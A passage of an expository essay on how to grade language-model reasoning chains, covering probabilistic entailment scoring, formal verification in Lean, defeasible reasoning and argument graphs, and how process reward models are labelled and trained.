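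3. Add the step to the premises with a probability equal to its score. Otherwise, leave it out.
4. Score the next step against whatever is now in the set, and continue to the end of the chain.
5. Repeat the whole process many times with fresh random draws, and average the scores for each step.

Suppose the facts in the question always go in, and they entail claim 1 with a score of 0.9. Claim 2 scores 0.95 if claim 1 is among the premises and 0.2 if it is not. Claim 1 is present in 90% of runs, so the average for claim 2 is

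$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.875$$

A grader that took claim 1 for granted would have given claim 2 a score of 0.95. In general, let $\alpha$ be one way of keeping some earlier claims and leaving out the rest, $C(\alpha)$ the claims it keeps, and $\mathcal{E}$ the entailment model. The score of step $k$ is

$$\tau_k = \sum_{\alpha} \mathcal{E}(C(\alpha), C_k) \cdot \Pr[\alpha]$$

For the facts in the question, $\Pr[\alpha]$ is the product of the terms $p_i^{\alpha_i}(1-p_i)^{1-\alpha_i}$, where $\alpha_i$ is 1 if fact $i$ goes in and 0 if it does not. (The published formula has $\alpha_i$ as the exponent of $1-p_i$ too, which is a misprint.)

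The number of ways to choose the premises doubles with every claim, so ARES estimates the sum by sampling. For a chain with $m$ steps, You and colleagues prove that every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of runs $N$ satisfies

$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A chain of ten steps needs 265 runs when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1. You et al. call this a guarantee of soundness, but it limits only the sampling error. An entailment model that approved every step, valid or not, would give each one a score of 1, and the guarantee would still hold.

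To test ARES on inherited errors, You and colleagues made chains from abstract rules and removed a rule that the chain needed. In one example, the chain derives SG from AZ, although no rule allows this, and then derives C6 from SG using an existing rule. Both steps are unsound. Checking the second step against all earlier claims gives it a score of 1.00 because those claims include SG, while ARES gives it 0.00 because it never added the claim about SG to the premises.

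The table gives macro-F1 on four test sets with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the grader.

| Test set | ARES | Each step against all earlier claims | Model judging the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mathematics) | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench (long chains) | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| Abstract rules with one missing | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
| Recipes with an ingredient missing | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |

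ARES averages 72.1% and reaches 90.3% on the abstract rules. On chains of 50 such steps it still scores close to 0.9, while the model judging the whole chain falls below 0.4. But both test sets with a missing rule or ingredient were built to contain inherited errors. On PRMBench, a plain model judge does as well as ARES, and with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the plain judge does better (0.675 against 0.636). ARES averages about 59% with that model. You et al. observe that inherited errors are less common in natural chains and that annotators don't always mark them.

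### Likely is not the same as entailed

You et al. illustrate their entailment model with a woman named Sarah, who puts on her running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun sets. The model might give "Sarah is going for an evening run" a score of 0.85, which they describe as the probability that the premises entail the hypothesis. But Sarah could be on her way to a gym, so the premises don't entail the hypothesis and the probability of entailment is zero. The 0.85 is the inductive strength of the argument, or how probable the run is given the premises.

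A line of algebra either follows or it doesn't, so a score of 0.85 for one reflects the grader's uncertainty about which. Rechecking the algebra should move the score close to 0 or 1, but rechecking won't make Sarah's run certain. "Sarah is probably going for a run" is fully warranted at 0.85 because it claims no more than the facts support, whereas "So x must be 5" has no warrant if the algebra is wrong. ARES applies one threshold to both steps, so it cannot check whether a step's stated confidence matches its support.

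The scoring scale adds to the problem. In the experiments, the language model picks one of seven labels, from "very likely" (1.0) through "neutral" (0.5) to "very unlikely" (0). A claim with no connection to the premises should get "neutral", so it joins the premises in half of the runs. A claim with a 95% chance of being true would probably get "very likely", so it counts as certain. Ten such claims, each relying on the one before, could all score 1.0, although the probability that all ten are true is about 0.60.

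Leaving out premises at random is also safer for entailment than for inductive support. Removing a premise never makes a new conclusion follow, so it cannot raise the score of a deductive step. An inductive step's score can rise if, for example, the question also mentions that Sarah has just broken her ankle. A run is then very unlikely, but the score goes back up to 0.85 whenever a random draw omits the injury.

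Even for deductive steps, a score depends on how much the entailment model can work out. In the example with claims 1 and 2, claim 2 scored 0.2 given only the question's facts. If the facts entail claim 1, and the facts and claim 1 together entail claim 2, then the facts alone entail claim 2, so an omniscient grader would have to give it at least 0.85 even without claim 1. A score of 0.2 makes sense only for a bounded grader that can't derive claim 2 unless claim 1 is written down.

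A stronger entailment model is therefore more likely to accept steps with gaps between them, like the grader that can factor 8051 at a glance. If it can do the ticket sum, it would give the bare assertion full marks. In the cancelling chain, it would reject the claims that one ticket in four was a child ticket and that a quarter of 60 is 20. It would then score "there were 20 child tickets" against the question alone and accept it. That score would show that the answer follows from the question, not whether the chain's reasons support it.

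### Searching for a tree of support

Reasoning about a patient or a legal case rarely consists of entailments, so a grader for it needs a way to represent weaker support. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method in which a language model labels how sets of earlier segments relate to a later segment, using the labels entailment, implied, neutral and contradiction. "Implied" covers cases like Sarah's run, where the premises make a conclusion plausible without proving it.

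A program then works backwards from each segment towards the question. It looks for at least one set of premises that entails or implies the segment, and it requires every premise in that set to be supported in the same way, back to the question. If it finds such a tree of premises, it labels the segment "supported". If some premises point to the segment but one of them can't be traced back to the question, the segment is "unsupported". If no premises point to it, it is an "orphan".

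Kohli and colleagues tested this on 100 solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems and 40 real cases from children's urology. For each clinical case, a language model recommended the next step in treatment and gave its reasons. Two physicians marked each of the resulting 305 segments. When the open model GPT-OSS-120B judged these segments directly, it accepted 95.0% of the good ones but rejected only 20.7% of the bad ones. When it supplied only the labels for the tree search, the method accepted 52.5% of the good segments and rejected 64.1% of the bad ones.

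The harmonic mean of those two rates rose from 0.340 to 0.577, but tossing a coin for every segment would score about 0.5. GPT-5.4-mini, judging directly, scored 0.568. On the mathematics, the best direct judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 0.724, and the best version of the tree search scored 0.676. The search makes a lenient judge much stricter, but these results don't show that it distinguishes good reasoning from bad more accurately than a good direct judge does.

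Part of the trouble is that the physicians marked whether a segment was clinically correct, while the search checks only whether the text supports it. Between 38% and 46% of the clinical segments were orphans, compared with 26% to 32% of the mathematical ones. A true statement of general medical knowledge can be an orphan because nothing in the case description leads to it. The scoring also counted hedged segments as bad, although a hedged claim needs less support than a confident one.

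The search also treats "supported" as all or nothing. A segment at the end of ten "implied" links gets the same label as one the question entails directly, provided each link joins nearby segments of the text. But weak support can get weaker still or disappear along a chain, so a complete tree of plausible links does not show that its conclusion is plausible.

### Translating steps into logic

Another option is to check entailment with a program that can prove it, instead of relying on a language model's judgment. In *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language with names, properties, relations and the words "all" and "some". A solver called Z3 then checks whether the translated step contradicts or follows from what the chain has established so far. The method reports any contradiction and adds each step that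 follows to the established statements.

Most steps do neither, because people and models leave obvious premises unstated. For these steps, a language model proposes premises from the question, a document or common sense, and the solver tries again. In one example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob. One step in the chain is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from his year of birth until the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. A document supplies the rule that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for benefits, and the solver can then prove that Charlie qualifies.

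Feng and colleagues mistakenly write that the method would report a contradiction if the chain had given Charlie's age as "at most 15". Someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15, so the claim is consistent with the premises but doesn't follow from them. The correct verdict is "ungrounded", the label for a step that the method can't derive even with added premises. A grader that looked only for contradictions would miss the unsupported step.

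The method approved 45.2% of chains on a set of logic puzzles, 25.3% on biomedical questions and 15.2% on questions about tax law. Without the search for missing premises, it approved 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%, so almost every chain that passed relied on a premise it had not stated. These added premises matter as much as the proof, because any step can be made to follow if a strong enough premise is added. Another language model therefore judges whether each added premise is acceptable. It accepted between 84% and 93% of the premises drawn from common sense.

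Feng and colleagues report the method's "precision", the share of approved chains with a correct final answer, as 94.1% on the puzzles, 84.3% on the biomedical questions and 87.0% on tax law. These figures don't measure whether the reasoning is sound. They are higher than the model's overall accuracy (75.8%, 81.4% and 80.0%), so approval is some evidence that the answer is right. But when the model revised its failed puzzle chains using the solver's feedback, the share that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while accuracy fell slightly, to 74.1%.

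As Feng and colleagues acknowledge, the solver proves only that the translated steps follow from the translated premises. It can't guarantee that the translation is faithful or that the premises are true. It would also accept the bare assertion about the tickets, because it would derive 20 itself once the model had supplied the facts from the question as premises.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

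Mathematicians remove most of these uncertainties by writing the entire proof in a formal language. Lean is a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks every logical step. In Lean, the ticket sum could look like this:

`theorem tickets (c : Nat) (h : c + 2 * c = 60) : c = 20 := by omega`

The part before `:=` is the statement that if c is a natural number, and c plus twice c is 60, then c is 20. The word `omega` calls a procedure that finds proofs of simple facts about whole numbers, and the kernel checks the proof it finds. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions, unless the kernel has a bug. This is true whether the proof came from an expert, a student or a language model, so a reader doesn't have to trust the author.

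The kernel can't check that the statement means what its author intended. If someone misread the question and typed 90 instead of 60, Lean would accept a proof that c is 30. If the shop also sold senior tickets, the theorem would still be true, but it would no longer answer the question. Definitions can mislead too. Lean rounds down when dividing natural numbers, so 7 / 2 is 3, and a theorem that uses this division may not mean what it appears to mean.

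A person therefore has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with the original problem. This is much less work than checking every translation in a chain. VeriCoT's verdict can be wrong if any step or added premise is badly translated, but as long as the formal statement is right, a Lean proof can derive the conclusion from the hypotheses in any valid way. Because the proof may differ from somebody's earlier argument for the theorem, it does not show that the earlier argument was sound.

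### Errors in the longest proof

Easwaran's example of a proof too long for one person to follow is the classification of finite simple groups, which shows both the strength and the limits of machine checking. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Under the classification, each finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in more than 500 articles.

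A theorem about finite simple groups can cover much less than their classification does. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs eight of the families and fifteen of the sporadic groups and proves that they are simple. This shows that certain groups belong on the list, but not that the list is complete. Lean would check both kinds of theorem equally strictly, so a reader has to look at the wording of the statement to see which one has been proved.

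On 26 October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the whole classification of finite simple groups, including the claim that the list is complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and that the result has about 43.1 million lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that it follows the original proof except for one theorem, which had to be proved another way.

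The classification is true, but its published proof had gaps. Most of the errors were small, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. Axiom also lists 34 places where more serious problems forced the formal proof to depart from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that mathematicians use to show that the classification is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof depended on an assertion that has counterexamples.

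Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) names one of them, a group called PSL₂(49). To fill the gap, Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to prove a new theorem, building on Solomon's work from 1976. Mathematicians had already found another large gap in the classification after announcing in 1983 that the proof was complete. Closing that one took a further 1,221 pages, finished in 2004.

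For forty years, then, the 1986 proof persuaded experts of a true theorem without supporting it. It lacked inferential warrant even before anyone knew of a counterexample, because an essential step relied on a false claim. A grader who looked only at the conclusion would have given it full marks. However, the 34 serious problems in roughly 15,000 pages amount to about one every 440 pages, and none of them overturned the classification. As with the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues examined, conclusions usually held despite errors in the arguments for them. Finding out which errors mattered required checking everything that depended on them.

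Nobody can read 43.1 million lines of Lean, but a reader who trusts the kernel needs to check only the final statement and the definitions behind it. These still need care. If the definition of a sporadic group were loose enough to include every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivially true. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a later project that made such definitions and statements easier to check. It is a formal version, released in November 2026, of a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. Permanent tags link every Lean declaration to the passage it formalizes, so a mathematician can read the two side by side and judge whether they mean the same thing.

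## What happens when further information can defeat a step?

A proof that Lean accepts stays valid whatever else we learn, because adding premises cannot undo an entailment. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and most reasoning outside mathematics lacks it. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock expects his keys to fall when he drops them, because dropped objects nearly always do. If he learned that a tornado was about to lift them, he would have to give up that expectation, even though dropped objects would still nearly always fall. If the argument were deductive, he could not give up the conclusion without also giving up a premise.

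Reasoning is defeasible when further information can defeat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes such reasoning as rationally compelling but not deductively valid. Diagnoses, legal judgments and forecasts depend on it. To grade a chain in one of these fields, we have to check both whether each step's premises support it and whether anything else we know takes that support away.

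### Two kinds of defeater

Suppose a wall looks red to us, and we conclude that it is red. If a reliable witness then says that the wall is white, we have a reason to deny our conclusion. Pollock calls this a rebutting defeater. If we learn instead that red lamps are lighting the wall, we have an undercutting defeater, which means that the wall's appearance no longer supports our conclusion. The lamps give us no reason to think that the wall isn't red, because a red wall would also look red under them.

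The difference shows up in the probabilities. Suppose the wall has a 0.2 probability of being red before we look. In ordinary light, red walls look red 95% of the time and other walls 5% of the time, so seeing a red-looking wall raises the probability to 0.83. Under the lamps every wall looks red, so the wall's appearance is no evidence of its color and the probability goes back to 0.2. If instead a witness says "white", and is nine times as likely to say so if the wall isn't red as if it is, the testimony lowers the probability from 0.83 to 0.35.

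Hearing the witness before looking would have lowered the probability from 0.2 to 0.03, while hearing about the lamps would have left it at 0.2. An undercutting defeater can therefore ruin an argument even though it has no bearing on the conclusion by itself. A grader that searched only for evidence against "the wall is red" would find the witness's testimony but miss the information about the lamps.

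Information can also undermine an argument, even a deductive one, by contradicting one of its premises. For example, the six senior tickets contradicted the assumption behind the ticket derivation.

### Deciding which arguments stand

Defeaters can have defeaters of their own. Consider three arguments about the wall:

- *A.* The wall looks red, so it is red.
- *B.* A sign by the door says that the room has red lamps, so the wall's look is no guide to its colour.
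- *C.* The caretaker says that the sign is left over from an old exhibition, so it is no guide to the lamps.

B undercuts A, and C undercuts B. Someone who has read the sign but not met the caretaker should give up A. After the caretaker speaks, A is a good argument again, although nobody has added evidence about the wall. Philosophers call this reinstatement, and several formal systems reproduce it.

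The computer scientist Ray Reiter introduced default rules in 1980. A default rule lets us draw a conclusion as long as certain things are consistent with everything we end up believing, including what we believe because of other default rules. For argument A, the rule could be

$$\frac{\text{looks red} \; : \; \text{is red and the light is ordinary}}{\text{is red}}$$

The part before the colon is what we must already believe, the part after it is what must be consistent with our beliefs, and the part below the line is the conclusion. A similar rule takes us from the sign to "the light is red", as long as our beliefs don't rule out that the sign is up to date. Without the caretaker's statement, we conclude from the sign that the light is red, and this conclusion blocks the rule about the wall. The caretaker's statement blocks the rule about the sign, so the rule about the wall applies again.

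For Pollock, an argument is defeated if some undefeated argument supports a defeater for one of its inferences, and undefeated otherwise. Nothing attacks C, so C is undefeated and defeats B. That leaves A with no undefeated attacker, so A is undefeated too.

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung left out the content of the arguments altogether. His argument graphs contain only arguments and arrows that show which attacks which. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. Let $F(S)$ be all the arguments that the set $S$ defends. Starting with the empty set, we apply $F$ until nothing changes:

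$$F(\varnothing) = \{C\}, \quad F(\{C\}) = \{A, C\}, \quad F(\{A, C\}) = \{A, C\}$$

The result is the grounded extension, the most cautious of Dung's ways to select the arguments that stand.

In a harder case from Pollock, Jones tells us it is raining and Smith, who is just as reliable, tells us it isn't. Each argument attacks the other, so Pollock's simple rules have no unattacked argument to start from. Dung's grounded extension is empty here. A preferred extension is bolder and takes a largest possible set of arguments that defends all its members and contains no internal attacks. There are two of these, one with Jones's argument and one with Smith's. Koons (2025), in *John Pollock's System*, sets out Pollock's later solution, which considers every labelling that obeys the rules and labels as many arguments as possible. A conclusion is warranted only if it is undefeated on every such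 labelling. "It is raining" is undefeated on one and defeated on the other, so we should suspend judgment.

Wolfgang Spohn objects that Pollock's system has no standard except intuitions about how a reasonable person would respond to each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same criticism to default logic. A more practical problem for grading is that a bare graph contains no information about strength. If Smith is right far more often than Jones, we shouldn't suspend judgment about the rain. Later systems, such as Henry Prakken's ASPIC+, add preferences between arguments to determine whether an attack succeeds, but someone still has to supply those preferences.

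### Evidence that the chain leaves out

Suppose a patient at the specialist clinic takes the disease test from earlier, and a model writes this chain: "Half of this clinic's patients have the disease. The test detects 90% of cases and comes out positive for 9% of healthy people. This patient tested positive. So the probability of disease is about 0.91, and the patient probably has it."

Every figure comes from the patient's record, the arithmetic is right, and "probably" fits a probability of 0.91. But the record also shows that the patient had a vaccine last month, and that this vaccine makes the test positive in everyone who receives it. The result would have been positive whether or not the patient was ill, so the probability of disease is still 0.5. The vaccine undercuts the diagnosis, so the chain doesn't support it.

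None of the lines in this chain is wrong, and a grader that checks each one against the record will find it grounded. A grader that sees only the chain cannot discover the vaccine. The requirement of total evidence is to judge a conclusion by everything we know that bears on it. Pollock builds this requirement into his definition of warrant, under which a conclusion is warranted, given all of someone's evidence, if an ultimately undefeated argument from that evidence supports it. So a grader has to compare the whole chain with the whole record.

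Only some of the entailment graders could pass this test. The entailment score in ReCEval would not account for the vaccine, because no step repeats it. ARES draws on all the facts in the question, so its entailment model could take the vaccine into account. The solver in VeriCoT uses first-order logic, which is monotonic. If a model had supplied the premise that everyone at this clinic who tests positive is ill, adding facts about vaccines would not stop the solver from deriving the diagnosis.

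A chain doesn't have to mention every piece of evidence. Suppose the record also shows that the patient was in a vaccine trial and received the placebo. That fact defeats the defeater and reinstates the diagnosis, so the original chain would be sound even though it mentions neither the vaccine nor the trial. A grader should therefore look for omitted defeaters that are themselves undefeated, rather than just count omissions.

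It is less clear how far the search should go. If the record mentioned the vaccine but not its effect on the test, only a reader with some medical knowledge would recognize the problem. It seems fair to judge a chain against what its intended reader knows, but not against facts that nobody has discovered.

### Steps after the first error

Defeat also matters inside a chain, because models often notice their own mistakes. Here is a chain for the ticket sum that does so:

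1. There were twice as many adult as child tickets, so one ticket in four was a child ticket.
2. A quarter of 60 is 15, so there were 15 child tickets.
3. But then there were 30 adult tickets, which makes 45 tickets, not 60.
4. So a quarter was wrong. Twice as many means that one ticket in three was a child ticket.
5. A third of 60 is 20, so there were 20 child tickets.

A common labelling rule for process reward models (PRMs) counts every step after the first error as wrong. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) propose replacing it with two rules. Under error propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. Under error cessation, a step is right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach.

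| Step | First-error rule | Propagation and cessation | Follows from what it relies on | Needed for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | no | no |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | yes | no |
| 3 | wrong | right | yes | no |
| 4 | wrong | right | yes | yes |
| 5 | wrong | right | yes | yes |

The first-error rule rejects steps 4 and 5, which justify the answer. In an argument graph, step 3 defeats step 1, and steps 4 and 5 derive the answer from the question without using any withdrawn claim.

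The rule originated for sensible reasons in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 800,000 human labels for the steps of mathematical solutions, but supervised their PRM only up to the first incorrect step so that they could compare it with a model trained on whole-solution labels. Both kinds of label reveal that a faulty solution contains a mistake, so by stopping at the first one, they ensured that the step labels added only its location. This also kept the labelling effort similar, since judging a solution without an answer key amounts to finding its first mistake. They did not argue that everything after that point is wrong.

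Recent defenders do give a reason of that kind. Jia and colleagues hold that later steps inherit the error, so their individual correctness is ill-defined. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, say that the correctness of later steps may become ambiguous. Step 2 above follows from step 1 but is false, so one annotator might reasonably pass it and another fail it. Jia and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling the solution so far instead of each step, and once that label is "contains an error", it never changes back.

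Such a label is true of the text, since a chain that withdraws a claim still contains it, but it doesn't describe support, which a chain can lose and regain. The ambiguity is also smaller than the defenders suggest. It disappears for step 2 if we ask separately whether the step follows and whether it is true, and steps 4 and 5 were never ambiguous. Jia and colleagues set self-correction aside in their main account.

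Yang and colleagues measured how much this matters for existing PRMs. They had PRMs judge whether solutions were correct, using two sets of solutions that all reached the correct final answer. In one set every step was right, and in the other the model had made mistakes and corrected them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B correctly judged 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones, compared with 93% and 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B and 79% and 27% for MathShepherd-PRM-7B.

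A PRM that Yang and colleagues trained with their two rules reached an F1 score of 0.828 on single steps, compared with 0.768 for the best rival. One language model used the rules to label the training data and another helped to label the test, so part of the lead may come from similarities in how the two models label steps. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) uses much the same rule, and counts a later step as wrong only if it contains a mistake itself or continues from the earlier error without correcting it. However, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still tests its PRM by the first-error rule, on finding the first errors in ProcessBench.

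Crediting every correction would also be a mistake, because a model can withdraw a claim that was right. A withdrawal is an attack on the earlier claim, and it succeeds only if the reason for it holds. In the ticket chain, the reason is that 15 and 30 make 45. A grader should check that sum, and not give credit just because the text contains "but then" or "wait".

### "Probably" and "certainly"

Suppose the patient never had the vaccine, so the probability of disease stays at 0.91. A chain that concluded "the patient certainly has the disease" would still be unwarranted, even if the patient turned out to be ill. Its premises would be true and undefeated, but they support only "probably". Toulmin's qualifiers mark the difference between "probably" and "certainly".

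Sometimes we can keep only the weaker claim, as in the lottery discussed earlier. Because one ticket must win, the arguments that each ticket will lose defeat one another, and Pollock holds that we shouldn't conclude that any particular ticket will lose. We can still conclude that each ticket is highly unlikely to win, because these claims can all be true together.

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether models match their confidence to their evidence. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence and asked how confident the models were in their answers. The evidence was either the original supporting text, that text plus contradictions of about half its sentences, text from another question, or a version of the original with each sentence replaced by a conflicting one. The table gives average stated confidence, followed by accuracy,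 for one set of questions per model.

| Evidence | GPT-4o, science questions | GPT-3.5, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93, 73% | 0.74, 8% |
| Original | 0.99, 92% | 1.00, 95% |
| Original plus contradictions | 0.98, 91% | 0.95, 78% |
| From another question | 0.86, 70% | 0.77, 7% |
| Conflicting | 0.88, 68% | 0.93, 2% |

Good evidence raised both confidence and accuracy. But irrelevant text, which should have had no effect, lowered GPT-4o's confidence. The worst case of overconfidence was GPT-3.5 on mathematics, where misleading working raised its confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 even though it then got almost every answer wrong.

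In a second test, Kim and colleagues wrote pairs of texts that both contained the correct answer but differed in strength. The stronger text might cite a respected authority rather than an anonymous post, or a controlled experiment rather than a witness. The models' stated confidence was higher with the stronger text (p = 0.015), and so was confidence measured by how often repeated answers agreed (p = 0.038). The probability the models assigned to the words of their answers showed no such effect. Stronger evidence didn't always make the models more accurate, and when stated confidence was the measure, they were more accurate with anonymous sources than with authoritative ones. These models are now old, and the test shows that confidence moved in the right direction but not whether it moved by the right amount.

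Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how much counterevidence it takes to overturn a belief, using coin tosses, for which an ideal answer exists. Someone who starts with no view about a coin's bias and sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses should give heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ on the next toss. One head in two tosses and 20 in 40 both give 0.5. But one more head moves the first estimate to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51, because the second rests on more evidence, so the probability alone doesn't show how much counterevidence is needed.

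Li and colleagues gave models 64 tosses, either written out in order or summarized as counts, and then added 16 new ones. They varied the proportion of heads in both batches and measured how strongly the model's estimate followed the old proportion (a slope $a$) and the new one (a slope $S$). The old evidence is then worth

$$w = 16 \times \frac{a}{S}$$

new tosses. An ideal reasoner has slopes of 64/82 and 16/82, so $w$ is 64.

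Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters answered without written reasoning. They gave the 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when the tosses were written out, and of 9 to 151 when they were summarized. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the tosses the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer was based on the wrong count.

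On this task, writing out the evidence made models weigh it by how much there was. Among three proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the summary and the written-out tosses a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the written-out tosses. However, a medical record, unlike a series of coin tosses, has no obvious total to write down.

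### Do language models give up a defeated conclusion?

Experiments on defeasible inference in language models go back to δ-NLI, a dataset that Rachel Rudinger and colleagues released in 2020. It tests whether models can tell if further information strengthens or weakens an inference. In the example of Sarah's evening run, news that she had broken her ankle would weaken the inference. Small models now do fairly well on δ-NLI. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) report 82.4% for Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. On Belief-R, a test of belief revision, the same model almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence called for it.

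Recognizing a defeater and acting on it are evidently different abilities. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested both. A program generated conversations about made-up things with names like "Kitylu", so that models couldn't rely on remembered facts. Each conversation set out some general rules and a hypothesis, then added one fact at a time. In the conversations about default rules, the model had to indicate after each fact whether the hypothesis held, and whether the fact strengthened it, weakened it or had no effect.

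When GPT-5.1 had accepted the hypothesis and the next fact defeated it, the model correctly changed its answer in 3.5% of cases. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of these defeating facts as weakening the hypothesis, but gave the right new answer only 20.3% of the time. Most models were much better at accepting facts that agreed with their earlier answers. For Qwen3-32B, the gap in accuracy between confirming and defeating facts was 67 percentage points without extended reasoning and about 1 point with it. Reasoning doesn't reliably close the gap, since GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model and also had a gap of 67 points. In conversations about inherited properties, which have a simpler structure, GPT-5-mini's gap was close to zero.

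A language model used as a grader might therefore correctly label the vaccine as weakening the diagnosis and still approve the diagnosis. Asking only for the label may also be unreliable. Gemma-4-31B's rate of correct "weakening" labels fell from 97.0% to 26.4% when Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of a fact before asking whether the hypothesis held.

Deveci and colleagues tested the more formal skills with 1,440 problems in ASPIC+, using a program to compute which arguments stand. The best of the 18 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems completely. The test did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. Gemini's weakest task was defeat diagnosis, which requires finding where the support for a claim fails and which defeaters are responsible. It solved 57.5% of those problems completely but scored 93.6 out of 100 with partial credit, so the answers it got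 wrong were usually close.

Training on such problems helped unevenly. Qwen3.5-4B's score rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on tasks such as constructing an attack or a defence, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on tasks that required analysing existing arguments. Finding the undefeated defeater that a chain has left out is an analysis task, and the arguments involved usually aren't listed.

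## Does a step support the answer if it makes a correct finish more likely?

Checking a step against everything that bears on it takes skill and time, so developers often train process reward models (PRMs) on a signal that is easier to collect. They have a language model finish the solution several times from a given step. The fraction of attempts that reach the known answer is the step's rollout value. A high value means the model will probably finish correctly from there, which is not obviously the same as the step being sound.

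### From human labels to rollouts

In earlier work, Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous cases, including poor suggestions that were technically valid, so "60 is an even number" would probably be neutral in the ticket sum. These labels mainly measured correctness, with some allowance for usefulness. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) makes a similar allowance, accepting a step in the wrong direction if the approach is logical. But it also rejects any step that would take extensive effort to check, even a valid one.

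Lightman and colleagues' process reward model (PRM) picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than a majority vote or a grader trained on final answers did. They then used the PRM instead of human annotators to label solutions for training smaller graders. Graders trained on labels for every step did best. When the labels covered only whole solutions, the PRM's labels worked better than labels from checking the final answer, because that check also accepts solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

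In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with rollouts. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A model called the completer finishes the solution $N$ times from that step. The soft label is $k/N$, where $k$ is the number of attempts that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any attempt does, and 0 otherwise. They used eight attempts per step to label about 440,000 solutions, and trained the PRM on the hard labels, which they called "has potential" and "no potential".

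The hard label is generous. If the completer has a probability $v$ of finishing correctly from a step, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in eight}) = 1 - (1 - v)^8$$

A step with only a 10% chance of a correct finish therefore gets the positive label 57% of the time, and a step with a 30% chance gets it 94% of the time. The rule can also give sound steps the negative label. If the completer solves a problem only 5% of the time, a sound step in that problem gets the negative label two-thirds of the time.

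Making more attempts does not fix this. With 64 attempts, a step with a 10% chance of success would almost always get the positive label, so the label would mean little more than that a correct finish is possible. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from four attempts agreed with theirs on 86% of the steps, but agreement fell as they added attempts, while the soft labels moved closer to the human ones.

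*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a simple model to show that positive labels are least reliable when they rest on a single success. If all success rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, a step with one success in eight has an expected rate of 0.2 and a step with eight in eight has 0.9, yet both get the same hard label.

### Progress as a difference in probability

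A rollout value resembles firmness because it is a final probability given the text so far. But the hypothesis is now "this model will end up writing 20" rather than "the shop sold 20 child tickets".

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should be the change in this probability. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the next action, here a language model choosing the next step. Setlur and colleagues measure the change with a separate policy, the prover. Let $V_t$ be the probability that the prover finishes correctly from the first $t$ steps, with $V_0$ its probability from the question alone. The reward for step $t$ is

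$$r_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

The change a step makes to the probability of a correct finish has the form of the difference measure D, $P(H \mid E) - P(H)$. The evidence $E$ is the new step, the background is the question and the earlier steps, and $H$ is "the prover will finish correctly".

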